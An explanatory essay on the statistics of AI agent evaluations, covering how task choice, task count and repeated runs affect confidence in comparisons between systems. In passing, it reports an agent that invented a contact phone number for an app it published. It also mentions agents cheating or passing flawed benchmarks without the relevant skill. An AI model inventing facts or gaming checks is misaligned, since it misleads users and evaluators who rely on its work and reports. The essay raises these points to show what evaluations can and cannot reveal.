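Making the wider claim means treating the five tasks as a sample from a *population* of tasks, as Miller does when calculating error bars. Psychologists often treat the words or pictures they show participants the same way, as *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), the uncertainty about an agent's average therefore depends on both the number of tasks and the number of runs per task.

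Suppose A's true lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of τ, and luck in the runs adds variation with a standard deviation of σ to the lead on any one task. With $n$ tasks and $R$ runs per task, the standard errors of A's average lead are

$$\text{these tasks: } \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{nR}} \qquad\qquad \text{tasks of this kind: } \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nR}}$$

More runs shrink only the terms with $R$ in them. If τ is 3 points and σ is 2 points, the standard errors are:

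| Design | These tasks | Tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 1 run each | 0.89 | 1.61 |
| 5 tasks, 5 runs each | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 5 tasks, 100 runs each | 0.09 | 1.34 |
| 25 tasks, 1 run each | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The second and fourth designs both use 25 runs per system, but the fourth gives about twice as much information about new tasks. A's actual leads vary much less than in this example, with a standard deviation of 0.71. But five leads are too few to estimate τ well. Even if leads are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation extends up to 2.0.

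### How evaluators choose the tasks

The formula for tasks of this kind assumes that they were drawn at random, but hardly any evaluations draw tasks that way. Garikaparthi and colleagues, for example, picked the ResearchGym papers by hand, and Ndzomga calls benchmark tasks in general "a convenience sample". With hand-picked tasks, a confidence interval still describes what would happen if someone picked more tasks in the same way, but nobody can say exactly how the original tasks were picked.

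METR (2026), which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, had no rigid selection criteria when it updated its task set. It thinks that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and that the two sets therefore estimate slightly different quantities. A change of subject can matter far more. According to METR (2026), models can handle tasks of roughly similar length in software and mathematics, but tasks that require looking at a computer screen have to be 40 to 100 times shorter.

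Similar tasks provide overlapping information, as repeated runs do. If A's leads on any two of the five tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the five provide about as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7 unrelated tasks. An older version of METR's set had only six tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and most of them came from security contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that this may reflect its developer's caution about hacking skills, in which case the score of zero is weak evidence about other tasks of that length.

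Choosing tasks that earlier systems failed biases the comparison against those systems. Suppose systems A and B each pass half of all tasks, and their failures are unrelated. An evaluator keeps only the tasks that B failed and reuses B's results. B now scores 0% and A about 50%, so δ is about 0.50 even though the systems are equally good. Running B again on these tasks removes the part of the gap that came from bad luck in its first runs, but not the part that came from picking tasks that are hard for B in particular.

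Removing tasks that every system passes is fairer, but it magnifies differences. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through the command line, dropped such "saturated" tasks in version 4.0. Suppose systems A and B both pass 80 of 100 tasks, A alone passes 10, B alone passes 5, and neither passes the other 5. The difference in pass rates, which here equals δ, is 0.05. Without the 80 tasks that both pass, it is 5/20 = 0.25. A still leads, but the larger δ describes only the tasks that at least one system fails.

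### How much one task can matter

A simple check is to leave out each task in turn and recalculate.

| Task left out | A's mean lead | δ | Within-task delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

δ ranges from 0.38 to 0.69, although A wins every task in every version. It rises most without task 1, because A's 2 on that hard task loses to four of B's five scores. By the 2006 cut-offs, the effect is "medium" without task 3 or 4 and "large" otherwise.

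Leaving tasks out can only show how much the result depends on the tasks that the evaluators happened to include. The within-task delta looks perfectly stable here because none of the five tasks favours B. Now suppose the evaluators had replaced task 5 with a task on which B scores 10 and A scores 3:

| | Original five tasks | With the new task 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of A, mean of B | 6.0, 4.0 | 4.8, 4.6 |
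| δ | 12/25 = 0.48 | (13 − 10)/25 = 0.12 |
| Within-task delta | 5/5 = 1.00 | (4 − 1)/5 = 0.60 |
| Exact matched test on the leads | p = 0.0625 | p = 1.00 |

Changing one task turns a "large" δ into a "negligible" one. The within-task delta falls less because it counts the new task as one loss, no matter how large the loss is. The p-value reaches its maximum because A's total lead is now only one point, and no pattern of signs gives a smaller one.

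With five tasks, replacing one changes one row and one column of the dominance matrix, which is 9 of the 25 cells. Each cell can go from +1 to −1, so replacing one task can move δ by up to 18/25 = 0.72. With 50 tasks, the limit is about 0.08. For the within-task delta, the limits are 0.40 with five tasks and 0.04 with 50.

A handful of tasks can change the result of even a large evaluation. METR (2026) estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours on the full set of 228 tasks, but 7 hours and 11 minutes without the 34 public tasks. METR attributes the drop mainly to the model's high scores on five tasks from RE-Bench. It considers those scores legitimate and regards the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in its results.

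### How many tasks are enough?

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished evaluations to see how early they could have stopped. For each pair of systems, Huang revealed the results in hundreds of task orders and checked whether the tasks seen so far gave the same winner as the whole benchmark. A number of tasks counted as enough if no more than 5% of the conclusions in either direction were wrong, the tasks covered each subject area in proportion, and at most 25% of comparisons remained too close to call.

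| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of systems | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 585 | 153 | 88 (15%) |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 6 | 70 (25%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | about 496 | 78 | about 447 (90%) |
| SWE-bench Lite (fixing software) | 300 | 276 | more than 285 (95%) |

The two software benchmarks needed so many tasks because comparisons stayed undecided, not because they came out wrong. After a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, errors were already rare, but 94% of comparisons were still undecided. The number of tasks needed also depended on the criteria. For SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the tasks were enough if one task fewer was required from each code repository, and 35% were enough if only leads of more than 10 percentage points counted.

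Choosing the cheapest tasks was a bad way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 11.5% as much as the whole set, but missed four of the five leads of more than 5 points that the full benchmark showed. Five tasks picked because they are convenient to run may miss such differences too.

Huang's smallest share of a benchmark was 5%, which is still 14 tasks. Huang also tested only whether part of a benchmark agrees with the rest of it, and states that the study makes no estimate for future tasks.

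Ndzomga's study comes closer to the five-task case. It used the results of 13 to 101 agents on each of eight benchmarks to test whether a subset of tasks would rank the agents in the same order as the full set. The best method kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, yet the rankings still had an average correlation of about 0.95 with those from the full set (1 would mean the same order). Keeping only the hardest tasks lowered the average correlation to 0.64, because tasks that every agent fails don't help rank them.

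On SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming problems, only four tasks were of medium difficulty. Ndzomga therefore left SciCode out of the main results, but it is the only case in either study with five or fewer tasks. Rankings from random sets of four SciCode tasks had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the full ranking. The correlations ranged from −0.19, a slightly reversed ranking, to 0.73. SciCode is unusually hard, so four tasks of suitable difficulty might do better elsewhere. But finding such tasks requires results from at least five to ten earlier agents, which the makers of five new tasks don't have.

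Ndzomga also reports how strongly agents' results on one task correlate with their results on another. The average is 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 0.12 on SciCode and 0.03 on Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites. The *Spearman–Brown formula* from educational testing uses this average, $r$, to predict how well the scores from two separate sets of $k$ tasks would agree:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

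With five tasks per set, the predicted correlations are 0.68, 0.41 and 0.13. These are rough figures, but they suggest that on some benchmarks the agents' ranking on a second set of five tasks would be almost unrelated to their ranking on the first.

Even the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 are too few to separate close competitors. Systems on its leaderboard attempt each task at least five times, yet resampling whole tasks shows no significant difference in 24 of the 25 pairs of systems ranked next to each other. Of all 325 pairs, 23% show no significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, the top two entries score 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0.

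The variety of tasks can matter more than their number. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nine benchmarks together and estimated how reliably they rank the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine raised the estimate from 0.44 to 0.75. Within a single benchmark, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have added at most 0.10. The main obstacle there was the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, because different models do better with different scaffolds. So if A and B use different scaffolds, A's lead is much weaker evidence about the models than about the complete systems. In a separate check, 15 random tasks from each benchmark almost reproduced the full ranking, with a correlation of 0.93, but that is 135 tasks in total.

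### What a few tasks can establish

One success is enough to show that a capability exists. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent published a breathing-exercise app. Humans stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. This single run shows that an agent can do most of this work.

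However, a success shows that the agent can do the task only if no human supplied the difficult step and the agent didn't find a finished solution online. The claim also shouldn't go beyond what happened. Apple accepted the app even though its sound switch did nothing and the agent had invented a contact phone number, so the run doesn't show that the agent builds good apps or behaves honestly. One success doesn't show how often to expect another either, since a system that succeeds in only 5% of attempts has a 23% chance of at least one success in five.

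A few tasks can also establish a very large and consistent gap on those tasks. In First Proof's third batch, ProofCouncil solved nine problems and the weakest entrant solved none, and reasonable doubts about luck or grading would not reverse that order. Wiedmann and colleagues found that guidance mattered more than any other setting on all three tasks where they could measure this. Agents given the most helpful guidance scored 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations (of repeated runs) higher than those given the least helpful. The order of the smaller effects was less stable, with model size second on two of the tasks and fourth on the other. When Wiedmann and colleagues switched to Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more than guidance, so even a large gap may hold only for the systems tested.

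### What a few tasks cannot establish

Five failures do not show that an agent lacks a capability. Lacking it would mean failing with every reasonable prompt, tool, time limit and attempt, so a single later success would refute the claim. Zero passes out of five are compatible with a true pass rate of up to 52%. In Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiments, 42% of the combinations of settings finished the task in some runs but not in others, so an evaluator who did only one run could easily have recorded an inability that the next run disproved. An agent may also fail because a website blocks it or a server limits its requests, so Kapoor and colleagues let humans remove such obstacles.

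Two systems with equal results on five tasks may still differ on others. If A and B both pass all five, the 95% interval for the share of all such tasks on which they would disagree runs from 0 to 52%. Near-equal performance on one task also may not carry over to the next. Doria and colleagues' models came within a point of the best people on one program but fell well short of them on the other.

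Five tasks also cannot reliably rank systems that are close. Suppose one system passes 60% of all tasks and another passes 50%, and their results are independent. On five random tasks, the better system scores higher only 50% of the time. They tie 24% of the time, and the worse system scores higher the other 26%. With 100 tasks, the better system would score higher about 91% of the time. Comparing more systems makes ranking harder, because five pass-or-fail tasks allow only six possible totals, so at least two of any seven systems must tie.

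The same limitation applies at the top of First Proof's table, where ProofCouncil solved only two more problems than GPT-6 Astra. Even if ProofCouncil solved every problem that Astra did, an exact matched test gives p = 0.5.

### A few realistic tasks or hundreds of easy questions?

Kapoor and colleagues defend small evaluations by arguing that large benchmarks often measure the wrong thing. Developers can train for any task that is precise enough for automatic grading, and test questions leak into training data, so scores can overstate what a system does in practice. Scores can also understate it when irrelevant obstacles stop an agent, because helping agents past them is impractical on hundreds of tasks. With one long task, experts can read the record of the run and notice cheating or fragile workarounds that a pass-or-fail score would not show, which is how the invented phone number was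 found.

This is a good argument. If a system would pass half of all realistic tasks, an estimate from five random ones has a standard error of 22 percentage points. That is very imprecise, but a benchmark that overstates the pass rate by 30 points is further off, and adding questions won't reduce that error. Ndzomga cites a review that found flaws in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks, which let agents pass without the relevant skill or gave credit for wrong results.

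The argument is weaker for comparisons between systems. If a benchmark inflates both systems' scores equally, the error cancels in the difference between them. A large benchmark with a shared bias may therefore be better at showing whether system A beats system B, even if five realistic tasks give a better idea of how good A is. This does not hold if the bias favours one system, for example because its developer trained it on similar questions.

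Kapoor and colleagues accept most of this. They say that open-world evaluations "cannot cleanly rank models", because differences between runs can exceed differences between agents, and they recommend such evaluations for finding out what an agent can do at its best. They answer the objection that a single realistic task is worthless, but that does not make five tasks a random sample, and expert grading doesn't change how much A's lead depends on the choice of task. Realism may even increase that dependence, because long, messy tasks probably differ from one another more than short questions do. If so, τ is larger and a result on one task is weaker evidence about the next.
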